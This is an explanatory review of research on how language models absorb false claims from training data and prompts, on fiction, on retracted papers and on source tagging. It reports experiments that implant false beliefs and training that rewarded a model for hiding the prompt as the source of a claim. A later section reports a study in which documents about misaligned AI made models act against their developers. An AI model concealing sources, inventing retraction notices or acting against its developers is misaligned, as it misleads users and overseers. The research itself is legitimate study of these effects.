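Predictability is a harder explanation to apply to the detailed disclaimer. Its summary of the claims should have made the documents easier to predict, yet it didn't prevent belief in plausible claims. This favours the role-play explanation, though a summary can't make all the detail in a 500-token document predictable. A better test would put a neutral sentence before each document, such as "The following article argues that cakes should bake at 450°F", and make it long enough that most of the document becomes predictable. If belief still formed, predictability alone would not explain the protection.

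Neither explanation fully accounts for the difference between chats and documents. The difference may arise because developers train chat models on many conversations in which a system prompt changes the model's behaviour for that conversation only. The model may therefore have learned to keep such changes separate from its usual behaviour, but had little practice doing so with an instruction at the top of an article.

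### False claims placed in the prompt

A claim in the prompt affects a model differently from one learned through fine-tuning, because the claim's source is visible to the model. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false claim and kept the most effective. Models given these prompts used the claims in tasks about as readily as fine-tuned models did, but often abandoned them when questioned.

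Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove this difference by training a single model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as belief only if it used the claim and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. Before training, their main model, Qwen3-8B, usually named the prompt when it went along with a claim, typically with a provenance signal such as "The provided facts state".

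They then fine-tuned the model on documents about many false claims, each with its claim in the marked part of the prompt. On simple questions about claims the model had never trained on, the belief rate rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and to 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model also held to the claims through two rounds of objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original.

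The trained model's internal activity changed as well. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after a false claim in the marked part of the prompt, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false claim and 0.010 after a true one.

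This would be a failure for a developer who wants trustworthy answers from retrieved pages, because the training taught a model to use a claim from its context without mentioning where the claim came from. The effect was weaker in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training, it went along with about 90% of the claims, but did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

The same experiments give direct evidence that contrasting text helps confine what a model learns to prompts that contain the claim. When Sutradhar and Roger trained only on the documents, the models also gave false answers after the claim had been removed from the prompt. The rate of false answers was 0.56 at the lowest learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) and 0.77 at the highest. In the final version, Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary questions with no claim, or an irrelevant one,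 and trained the model to answer as the original had. With this mixture and the lowest learning rate, belief stayed at the original level when the claim was not in the prompt.

It is harder to tell whether any of these models believes anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is often unclear whether a prompt changes a model's beliefs, makes it lie or starts a role-play. Sutradhar and Roger ran into this problem at a later stage, when they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. A model could earn that reward by hiding its source without believing the claim any more firmly.

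### Why models don't believe in Hogwarts

Models are very good at identifying famous fictional things as fictional, even though they train on many novels. This is surprising if labels have so little effect. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an analysis by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Sutradhar and Roger asked Qwen3-8B whether 24 well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts and the Tyrell Corporation, were real or fictional. The average probability it gave to "real" was 0.002.

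Part of the explanation is that other text contradicts the novels. A model reads about spells in fantasy books, but it also reads physics textbooks, accident reports and millions of pages in which people open locked doors with keys. If it predicted magic everywhere, it would predict these pages badly. What models had already learned also worked against the egregious false claims that Slocum and colleagues trained them on. Before training a model on a claim, they measured the probability it gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions, and this predicted fairly well how firmly the model would come to hold the claim.

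Another protection comes from what people write about the books. Reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites say that Hogwarts is a school in the Harry Potter novels, so the name often appears in training text with Lewis's prefix. The model can also use this discussion to describe Hogwarts without making claims about a real school. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats fictional statements as a separate class in its experiments. These statements, about invented cities, medicines and words, are probably familiar to a model from training but are neither true nor false of the real world.

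The amount and timing of training differ too. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Nearly all of this text was about a single claim, and all of it came at the end of the model's training. A 100,000-word novel has perhaps 130,000 tokens, and only a few sentences may state any particular fact about its setting. In pretraining, those sentences are scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects, and much of that text comes later and can overwrite what the model learned.

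Overwriting may affect ordinary made-up facts more than strange ones. Sun et al. report in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* that models forgot mundane fabricated facts much faster than ones that conflicted with common knowledge. The conflicting facts also affected answers to unrelated questions more. A strange claim can have a lasting effect on the weights even if the model rejects it when asked to critique it, so these results are compatible with the finding that egregious claims are hard to implant.

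Fine-tuning a model on one false claim can also make it more likely to label other fictional things as real, especially unfamiliar ones. Sutradhar and Roger made up 24 names, such as the town of Harrowdeen and the Ondari River, and asked models whether each was real. The average probability of "real" was 0.008 for the original model and 0.343 across 25 fine-tuned models, each trained on documents that confidently presented one false claim. For famous fictional things, the average rose only to 0.063.

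These figures come from a question that offers "fictional" as an answer, whereas a user who asks for the bus times to Harrowdeen doesn't suggest that the place might be fictional.

### A village known from one novel

A fictional place is a harder case than Hogwarts if nothing contradicts it and nobody discusses it. A hypothetical example is a realistic novel from the 1930s set in Dunmarrow, an invented village six miles from Carlisle, a real city in northern England. The village has a church with a crooked tower and a cattle market on Thursdays. No critic has written about the book, and no encyclopedia mentions the village.

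The novel's cattle market in Dunmarrow, an invented village near Carlisle, is physically plausible, so a model has no reason to doubt it on those grounds. Lists of real villages near Carlisle omit Dunmarrow, but a missing name hardly affects next-word prediction. The words "a novel" appear only once, on the title page, and developers often split long books into pieces for training, so most of the text may reach the model without them. The writing itself still contains signs of fiction, such as dialogue and access to characters' thoughts. These may help the model treat the passage as a story, but the story also contains correct facts about Carlisle, so recognising the genre isn't enough to identify which details are invented.

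What the model learns should then depend mainly on how often the claim appears and what text surrounds it. Nobody seems to have run this test, so the following are predictions.

| Training text | Likely answer to "Where is Dunmarrow?" |
|---|---|
| One copy of the novel | A guess, or an admission that the model doesn't know |
| Many copies of the novel, with no discussion of it | Near Carlisle, stated as fact |
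| Many copies, with reviews that call the village invented | A fictional village near Carlisle |
| One copy, with several travel pages that mistake the village for a real one | Near Carlisle, stated as fact |

The second prediction assumes that repeating documents has an effect similar to varying them. Slocum and colleagues found that for plausible claims they could use far fewer documents and repeat them, with little loss of belief when they questioned the model directly, but egregious claims needed more variety. On this evidence, it is easier to implant belief in an ordinary invented village than in a school of magic, provided the model sees the village often enough.

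Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct study, *FictionalQA*. They had GPT-4o invent events with made-up people and places, avoiding science fiction and fantasy, and write each one up as news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of samples, 5% from these documents and the rest from ordinary web text. The study used questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the documents.

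The models got better at answering multiple-choice questions about the invented events. They learned least from structured lists of plainly stated facts and more from the varied documents, which agrees with Slocum and colleagues' findings on variety. Some results suggested that the models had partly picked up the general style and content of the invented material rather than individual facts, so the improvement overstates what they learned about each event.

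These documents described invented events without labelling them as invented. The study therefore shows that models can learn plausible fictional facts from a modest 5% of the training mixture, though one novel would make up far less than that. It did not test whether the models would describe the events as real, or whether a label would have changed the result.

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues suggest that copyright holders add plausible but fictitious facts to their text so that they can trace copying. If a model later knows one of these facts, the owner has evidence that its developers trained it on the text. The method works only if models don't reliably separate the invented facts from the real ones around them.

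Researchers could test this for fiction by inventing a few hundred villages and describing each in either a short story or a travel article. Half the stories and half the articles would have a label saying that the place is imaginary. The researchers would train models on different numbers of copies of these texts, then ask for directions to each village without mentioning fiction. Comparing the answers for labelled and unlabelled stories would show what the label adds to the signs of fiction already in the prose.

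### Stories about misbehaving AI

Fiction can also teach a model how to behave. A model that learns to predict a story in which an AI system deceives its makers also learns one pattern of AI behaviour, even if the story contains no sentence that anyone would repeat as fact.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on differing amounts of text about AI systems that behave badly or well. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, made the models noticeably more likely to act that way. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them. The study did not compare stories with essays, so it does not show how much it matters that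 a text is fiction.

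## Retracted papers and a status the text does not show

A scientific paper, unlike a novel or a satire, is meant literally. It has a sober tone, includes data and references, and is written to be believed. If the journal later retracts it, an unmarked copy may therefore contain nothing to warn even a careful reader.

A retraction can also come long after other people have copied and cited the paper. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Journals had retracted 55% of them within two years of publication, but one paper from 1975 was not retracted until 2020. Sometimes the cause lies in other papers. According to Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*, a journal retracted a 2006 review by the German researcher Joachim Boldt because other journals had since retracted several of the key studies it cited.

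### Where the notice sits

A publisher may add "RETRACTED" to the title, stamp a watermark on the PDF or publish a retraction notice as a separate article. Databases also record retractions. Wherever the publisher puts the notice, some copies of the paper will lack it.

| Place of the notice | Copies that lack it |
|---|---|
| The title on the journal's website | PDFs, abstracts and references that someone saved before the retraction |
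| A watermark on the PDF | Older PDFs, and plain text if the extraction program skips the watermark |
| A separate article that links to the paper | The paper itself, when someone downloads it alone |
| A database entry | Every copy of the text |

A preprint sits on a different website from the journal's version, so it doesn't carry the retraction notice unless someone adds one there. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers had a clear label on at least one public version. Publishers also mark retractions in very different ways, according to an expert on research tools quoted in MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025).

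Databases also disagree about which papers have been retracted. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared PubMed with the large database of retractions maintained by Retraction Watch, a news site. PubMed flagged only 89% of the retracted papers that were in both, while Retraction Watch lacked 3,205 papers that PubMed flagged.

Other people's summaries of a retracted paper carry no retraction notice either. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) separates citations that editors added before a retraction from those they added afterwards. An editor who cited a paper before its retraction made no mistake, but the sentence citing it misleads readers if nobody updates it. A model trained on that sentence may never see the paper itself.

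### Models that answer without searching

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model considers a paper's status when judging its quality. The researchers chose 217 papers that had received heavy attention in the news, Wikipedia and social media. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, official expressions of concern or criticism elsewhere. The researchers gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to grade the research from one star to four.

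None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. For 73% of the papers, the average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The researchers had also mistakenly submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts. Those two papers averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, so the model could apparently respond to a notice when the input included one.

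The prompt included no question about retraction, so this test can't show whether a model lacked information about a paper's status or had it and didn't use it. The grades still fairly reflect what a user would receive, since anyone asking about a paper's quality would want to know that the journal had retracted it.

Thelwall and colleagues also extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the same model ten times whether each was true.

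| ChatGPT's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were therefore at least partly favourable, and the model called 12 of the claims true all ten times. One claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only evidence for the species was a fossil that turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

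The two-thirds figure isn't an error rate, because a retraction usually leaves a claim unsupported rather than proving it false. The cheetah claim was the only one the researchers could show to be false. They didn't test claims from sound papers, so it's unclear whether the model favoured the retracted ones. The model was more careful about some health topics, and three of the five claims it doubted every time concerned COVID-19.

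*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026), a later study, tested knowledge of retraction status directly. Thelwall gave the titles and abstracts of 161 papers from the earlier set to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Journals had retracted all 161 papers before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended. The models couldn't search the web.

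| Model | Retracted papers recognised | Retractions denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas chance would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 papers, so they must have learned something about those retractions. When they denied a retraction, they often gave the reason that the title and abstract showed no sign of one. The instruction to answer from the title and abstract may have encouraged this. Asking instead what they remembered about the paper might have produced more correct answers.

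Even the correct answers usually came with a wrong explanation. For example, Gemma's explanation for the retraction of a superconductivity paper was fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

For comparison, Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals published by MDPI. The models made 28 false claims of retraction when they saw only titles and abstracts, and 55 when they saw full texts. One answer contained a complete retraction notice in which everything except the paper's title was invented, including a list of works the authors had supposedly plagiarised and an editor's signature.

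This collection accidentally included three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full texts, the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine answers. They did far better with the label than when they relied on training alone.

### Misses and false flags in a large collection

Suppose that a library uses GPT OSS 120B to check 100,000 papers, of which 200 are retracted. If the model recognises 18% of these, it finds 36 and misses 164. If it also wrongly flags 28 of every 34,070 sound papers, it makes about 82 false claims:

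99,800 × 28 ÷ 34,070 ≈ 82

The library would then have 118 flagged papers, and only 36 of them, or 31%, would really be retracted.

However, the 18% is for GPT OSS alone, while the 28 false claims come from all three models together, and Thelwall doesn't say how many each one made. Those 28 were among only 48,831 usable answers that the three models gave about the sound papers in that test. For the full-text test, Thelwall does report separate counts, with 40 false claims from GPT OSS and 15 from Gemma. The table shows how much the choice matters.

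| False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 28 per 34,070 papers (titles and abstracts, all models) | 82 | 31% |
| 28 per 48,831 usable answers (same test) | 57 | 39% |
| 40 per 34,070 papers (full texts, GPT OSS only) | 117 | 24% |

The figure in the last row could be too low, because GPT OSS may not have given a usable answer for every paper. In all three rows the model misses 164 retracted papers, so when it doesn't flag a paper, that is very little evidence that the paper hasn't been retracted.

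The assumed recognition rate is generous to the model, because the 161 papers were among the most publicised retractions and publicity gives a model more text from which to learn a paper's status. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that papers with more citations before retraction received more attention when they were retracted. If the model recognised only 5% of ordinary retracted papers, it would find 10 of the 200, and with 82 false flags, only 11% of its flags would be correct.

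Retracted papers are also rarer in most collections. Mohasel Arjomandi matched 44,401 retracted items to a citation index of 107 million works, about 0.04% of the index. At that rate, the library would have about 40 retracted papers. The model would find seven of them, and about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Chatbots could be far more likely to wrongly flag an unretracted paper if its author has many retractions. Konradin Metze, a researcher at the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. The list included 50 retracted and 50 unretracted papers by J. Boldt, an author with many retractions, and 32 papers by other authors named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reported that the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers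 on average. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other authors.

So the chatbots seem to have judged papers partly by their author. Thelwall had removed authors' names from the MDPI papers, which may help explain why his models made so few false claims. But journals were still retracting Boldt's papers in 2026, so some of the 18% may have been premature rather than wrong.

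Metze and colleagues questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later. Some answers now described a paper as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted, but Metze considered these answers useless in practice.

### Tools that search

A system that searches the web can find a retraction that its model never learned about. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, of which ten were the most cited and five the most recently retracted. For each paper they asked every tool five things:

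1. To give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. To list relevant articles on the same topic.
3. To summarise the paper.
4. Whether the paper was retracted.
5. Why it was retracted.

They asked every question twice. The last column of the table counts how often the second answer received a different mark.

| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Used the paper without a warning in questions 1 or 2 (of 15) | Marks that changed (of 75) |
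|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The last three tools, which are made for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools search a fixed collection of papers that their makers don't regularly update with new retractions. The general chatbots can draw on the wider web. But the study compared whole products, so it can't separate the effect of searching from differences between the underlying models.

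Parts of the scoring were lenient. A tool that never mentioned the retracted paper passed the first two questions, whether it had rejected the paper or failed to find it. A tool that called every paper retracted would have passed the fourth question, because the researchers didn't ask about the status of any sound papers.

Tests by a journalist at MIT Technology Review support the idea that outdated collections caused many of the failures. In June 2025 the journalist asked four search tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit referred to 5 of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. By August, after its makers added retraction data, Consensus cited only 5.

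Some tools sometimes warn users that a paper has been retracted. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each conclusion. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and noted a retraction in 46. Grok 3 used one in 69 and noted a retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 answers. None of the three described any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

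This test was easier than most in two ways. Yao and colleagues found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so a chatbot that looked up the title would have found the label. They also asked for one particular study, which made its status hard to overlook. A model asked for an overview of a subject has to condense many papers and can easily drop the label from one title.

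ChatGPT 4o-mini never mentioned a retraction in 6,510 reports, while ChatGPT-4o mentioned one in most of the answers where it used a retracted paper. The models, papers and questions all differed, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of searching. Researchers would have to ask one model the same questions with and without search to measure that. The search products in these studies date from 2025, and newer versions may do better.

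### Can a model infer a retraction from the text?

A model that can't look up a paper's status might still notice a problem with the paper, but only if the problem shows in the text. A false step in a proof does, but a failure to obtain patients' consent usually doesn't. The text of Boldt's 2006 review couldn't have revealed that journals would later withdraw the studies it relied on.

In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, the most direct attempt, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with eight billion weights to predict retractions, using 10,000 biomedical papers, about a quarter of them retracted. The model's input was each paper's title, abstract, authors, institutions and journal, along with ratings of how prominent the last three were. Its average F-score was 76.2% with the ratings and 66.5% without them.

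Four models without this training averaged between 17% and 49%. Even the best did little better than a program that called every paper retracted, which would average about 47% on the same test sets because so many of the papers in them were retracted. The specially trained model did find something useful, but part of it was the journal's reputation. A test for bias found signs that a low-ranked journal had affected the prediction for 46% of the papers. The model therefore guesses a paper's status partly from where it was published, which puts honest authors in minor journals at a disadvantage and may protect fraudulent ones in famous journals.

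*Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 sound papers from the same journals and years, which reduced the influence of reputation. The fraudulent papers used fewer adjectives, perhaps because their authors had no real events to describe. A program using single words and word pairs classified 75.6% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

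That is good evidence that fraud can affect the writing, but it is far from a usable test. Another of Markowitz's programs, which counted categories of words, caught 75.1% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32% of the sound ones. If all 200 retractions in the library of 100,000 papers were for fraud, the program would catch 150 of them and wrongly flag almost 32,000 other papers, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

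Most retractions don't involve proven fraud. Markowitz had language models sort 16,663 retraction notices by cause, and they classified 1,540 as fraud. The rest cited other causes, such as plagiarism or honest error, or didn't make the cause clear.

A paper's reference list is another clue to retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 0.27% of those that cited one already retracted paper, nearly eight times the 0.035% rate for those that cited none. But checking for such citations would miss most retractions, because 84% of the papers that journals retracted had cited no retracted work.

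A model could look for the error itself instead of predicting the retraction. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested this on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv after finding a serious mistake. About half were in mathematics. Each model could report up to five problems, and two other language models judged whether any of these problems matched the authors' explanation for the withdrawal. OpenAI's o3 found the stated mistake in 48% of papers when given the PDF and 51% when given the source file.

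Finding half of such errors is impressive, and newer models would probably find more. But the result doesn't carry over well to retractions in general, because Zhang and Abernethy left out papers with problems a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript, such as unreliable raw data, a bug in the code or an error in an important source. These are common reasons for doubting a laboratory study or a clinical trial.

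The models also reported many problems that the judges did not accept. Both judges agreed with only about 30% of o3's reports. All the papers in the test were flawed, so the test can't show how often o3 would report problems in a sound one. Thelwall's results give some idea of the risk. He also asked his three models whether the MDPI papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma reported them in at least 97% of the papers in every journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. When a model finds clear errors in nearly every paper, its criticism of a particular one is weak evidence that a journal will retract it.

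### How often people mention a retraction

Researchers often overlook retractions too. Hsiao and Schneider collected 13,252 passages from biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. This count was generous, because if an article mentioned the retraction once, all its citations of that paper counted as acknowledging it.

The rate is much higher for notorious papers. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, which *The Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 360 (71.7%) of the 502 works that cited it between 2011 and 2018 documented the retraction. Publicity probably also raises AI models' scores on tests that use famous retractions.

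Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi found that papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as similar papers in good standing before they were retracted, and 0.47 times as many two years afterward. But *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 621 of 792 retracted papers with citations were cited at least once after the retraction. Some of the citing authors may have used an old PDF or copied the reference from another article.

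These habits also affect what models learn. Hsiao and Schneider found another 28,439 passages from before the year of retraction, which don't mention it. If a model's training data included both groups, about 1.7% of the passages would acknowledge the retraction. Writers usually make clear that Hogwarts comes from a novel, but hardly ever say that a journal withdrew a paper they are discussing. This may be one reason the models recognised so few retractions, even those that were years old.

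ChatGPT-4o noted a retraction in 62% of the answers that used a retracted stem-cell paper, well above the 5.4%. The comparison favors the chatbot, because its users asked it to identify one study, while a researcher may cite a hundred papers in passing. A chatbot's omissions can also reach many more people, because the same model answers everyone who asks about the subject.

### Sound claims in retracted papers

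A retracted paper's findings may still be sound. Thelwall and colleagues list the main causes of retraction as plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes. Only misconduct and mistakes normally undermine the findings. If a journal retracts a paper because the authors had already published it elsewhere, the evidence is still as good, and a model can cite the first version.

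Retractions for ethical violations are harder to deal with. A study done without proper consent may have accurate results, but the journal has decided that it shouldn't be part of the scientific record. Thelwall and colleagues think a model could reasonably use such findings or leave them out, and that the system's designers should decide.

This objection has some force against the test of 61 claims, although the researchers excluded papers that journals retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. A claim from a paper with fabricated data can still be true, and other studies may have confirmed it. If a model answers yes because of those studies, its answer is correct. To count the real errors, someone would have to check the independent evidence for every claim.

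The objection is much weaker when the answer relies on the retracted paper itself. In the other tests, this happened whenever a tool used a retracted paper without a warning, which is laundering even if the claim is true.

People also have good reasons to cite retracted papers openly. Hsiao and Schneider found that when authors acknowledged a retraction, they most often cited the paper as related work or as an example of problematic science. Others cited it to explain why they had excluded it from a review, or because they had tried to reproduce its results. A chatbot that refused to discuss retracted work couldn't tell a parent what happened to Wakefield's paper. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that research tools should exclude retracted papers or flag them clearly, while general chatbots may do better to discuss them and state their status.

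A reader can't tell from the word "retracted" alone whether the authors invented their data or published the same article twice, so a useful warning also gives the reason. The models Thelwall tested usually got the reason wrong when they answered from memory, and a false accusation of fraud can seriously harm an honest author. A model should take the reason from the journal's notice or note that it doesn't have the reason.

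## Attaching source information to training data

A model can't take account of a masthead, a title page or a retraction notice that its developers removed before training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) write in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers normally train on the raw text and discard its source, author and date. Developers could instead attach a source tag, a marker of origin such as a web domain, to each document. This would reduce laundering only if a model can learn to weigh a document by its tag, and the experiments with disclaimers give some reason to doubt that it can. But a tag, unlike a disclaimer above a single false claim, can recur across thousands of documents, and a model may learn from them how far to rely on documents that carry it.

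### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with tags that were random strings, so at the start nothing marked one tag as more reliable than another. They wrote six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of death, and replaced most of the names with random aliases such as "xyz". Short "definitions" linked the aliases to the people, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag.

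The experiment had two stages of training and a test:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions and question-answer pairs, all as separate documents. Under the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person in the definition, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Under the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted.
2. They trained the same model on new definitions only, with new people and new aliases. Some had the reliable tag, some the unreliable one, and some a third tag that the model had never seen. With no question-answer pairs in this stage, the training gave no reward for treating the tags differently.
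3. They asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered as if a definition were true more often when the definition had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of all the definitions about equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them afterwards. Developers would want something close to this for satire, so that a model knows what The Onion published without treating it as fact when answering questions.

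The effect first became noticeable in a model with one billion weights and grew with size. The researchers also found it in other models, including Llama 2 7B. On questions like those in the first stage, the effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, but on that test the model also did better on definitions with the unseen tag than on those with the reliable one. If it had simply learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have done worse with the unseen one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this anomaly, which disappeared when they trained the model on the material from both stages together. The safest interpretation is that the model learned to tell the two familiar tags apart, and it is less clear that it learned anything as general as trust.

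The cause is also uncertain. One hypothesis is that the first stage leaves the weights at a point where learning a reliably tagged definition also improves the answers to questions about it. The researchers found some support for this, since the weight changes for definitions and for matching questions pointed in more similar directions under the reliable tag. Another hypothesis is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to draw on one kind. The evidence went against a simple version of this, because a classifier could not tell from the model's activity while it answered which tag an alias had come with. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a broader interpretation, in which a model infers how reliable a source is from training data that agree with it or contradict it.

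### Why a famous name may not work like a tag

Slocum and colleagues found that training documents implanted false claims in models about as firmly when they credited famous institutions as when they credited invented ones. This is compatible with the Cambridge-led experiment, because the tag there predicted truth perfectly and a famous institution's name does not. UC Berkeley, for example, appears both in real reports and in The Onion's article about eating rocks.

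The researchers also varied how reliably a tag marked true definitions, and the results support this explanation. When the tag went with true definitions only half the time, the model ignored it. As the tag became more reliable, the gap between the tags grew. At 95% reliability, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with its own question-answer pairs. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions where an annotation marks one option. The more reliably the annotation had marked the right option in training, the more often the model followed it, even when it marked a wrong one.

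The range of sources may also matter. Each of Slocum and colleagues' models was trained on only one kind of source, so it could not learn that some sources were right more often than others. Nobody seems to have tested both explanations by giving real institutions a good or bad record in the training data.

A model can judge a source's reliability only by how well it agrees with the model's other training text, and a source can agree with that text without being true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent. The Onion should look unreliable by this measure, because other pages contradict much of what it publishes. But no other text contradicts a realistic novel's description of the cattle market in the invented village of Dunmarrow, so a tag unique to that novel would give the model no information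 about its reliability. A tag shared by all novels could help, because the model could learn from novels that other text does contradict and apply what it learned to the rest.

### Web domains in front of documents

Metadata conditioning applies the idea to ordinary pretraining by placing information about each document before its text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) made an early argument for it by measuring how many facts about invented people a model could store. One-eighth of the training text was useful biographies, which presented each fact 100 times. The rest was junk biographies of so many people that each person rarely recurred. The junk cut the amount the model stored about the useful people to a twentieth. When a special token preceded every useful biography, the model stored half as much about those people as it would have without the junk. With the token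 and 300 presentations of each fact, the loss disappeared.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a domain name such as wikipedia.org would work the same way, and that the model would identify the useful domains without being told. Their junk text was less repetitive than the useful text but no less true. The experiment therefore shows that a tag can help determine what a model stores, but a model could also treat a site that repeats the same falsehoods as useful.

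Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried it with real web pages, in a method they call MeCo. They use the example of pages about Tim Cook as head of Apple, which include biographies and also a meme that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". With the domain in front, a model can learn to expect different things from each. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a document and c is its domain, the two kinds of training maximise these sums:

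ordinary pretraining: Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

with metadata: Σ log P(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The second sum still covers only the document's tokens, so the model can use the domain to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the domain. Gao and colleagues leave the domains out for the last 10% of training, which they call the cooldown, so that the model also works without them.

They trained models with 1.6 billion weights on 160 billion tokens and averaged their scores on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

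| In front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Domain, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random code for each domain | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |
| Domain, with no cooldown | 50.3 |

MeCo raised the score by one point. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, and MeCo needed a third less data. Each figure comes from a single training run.

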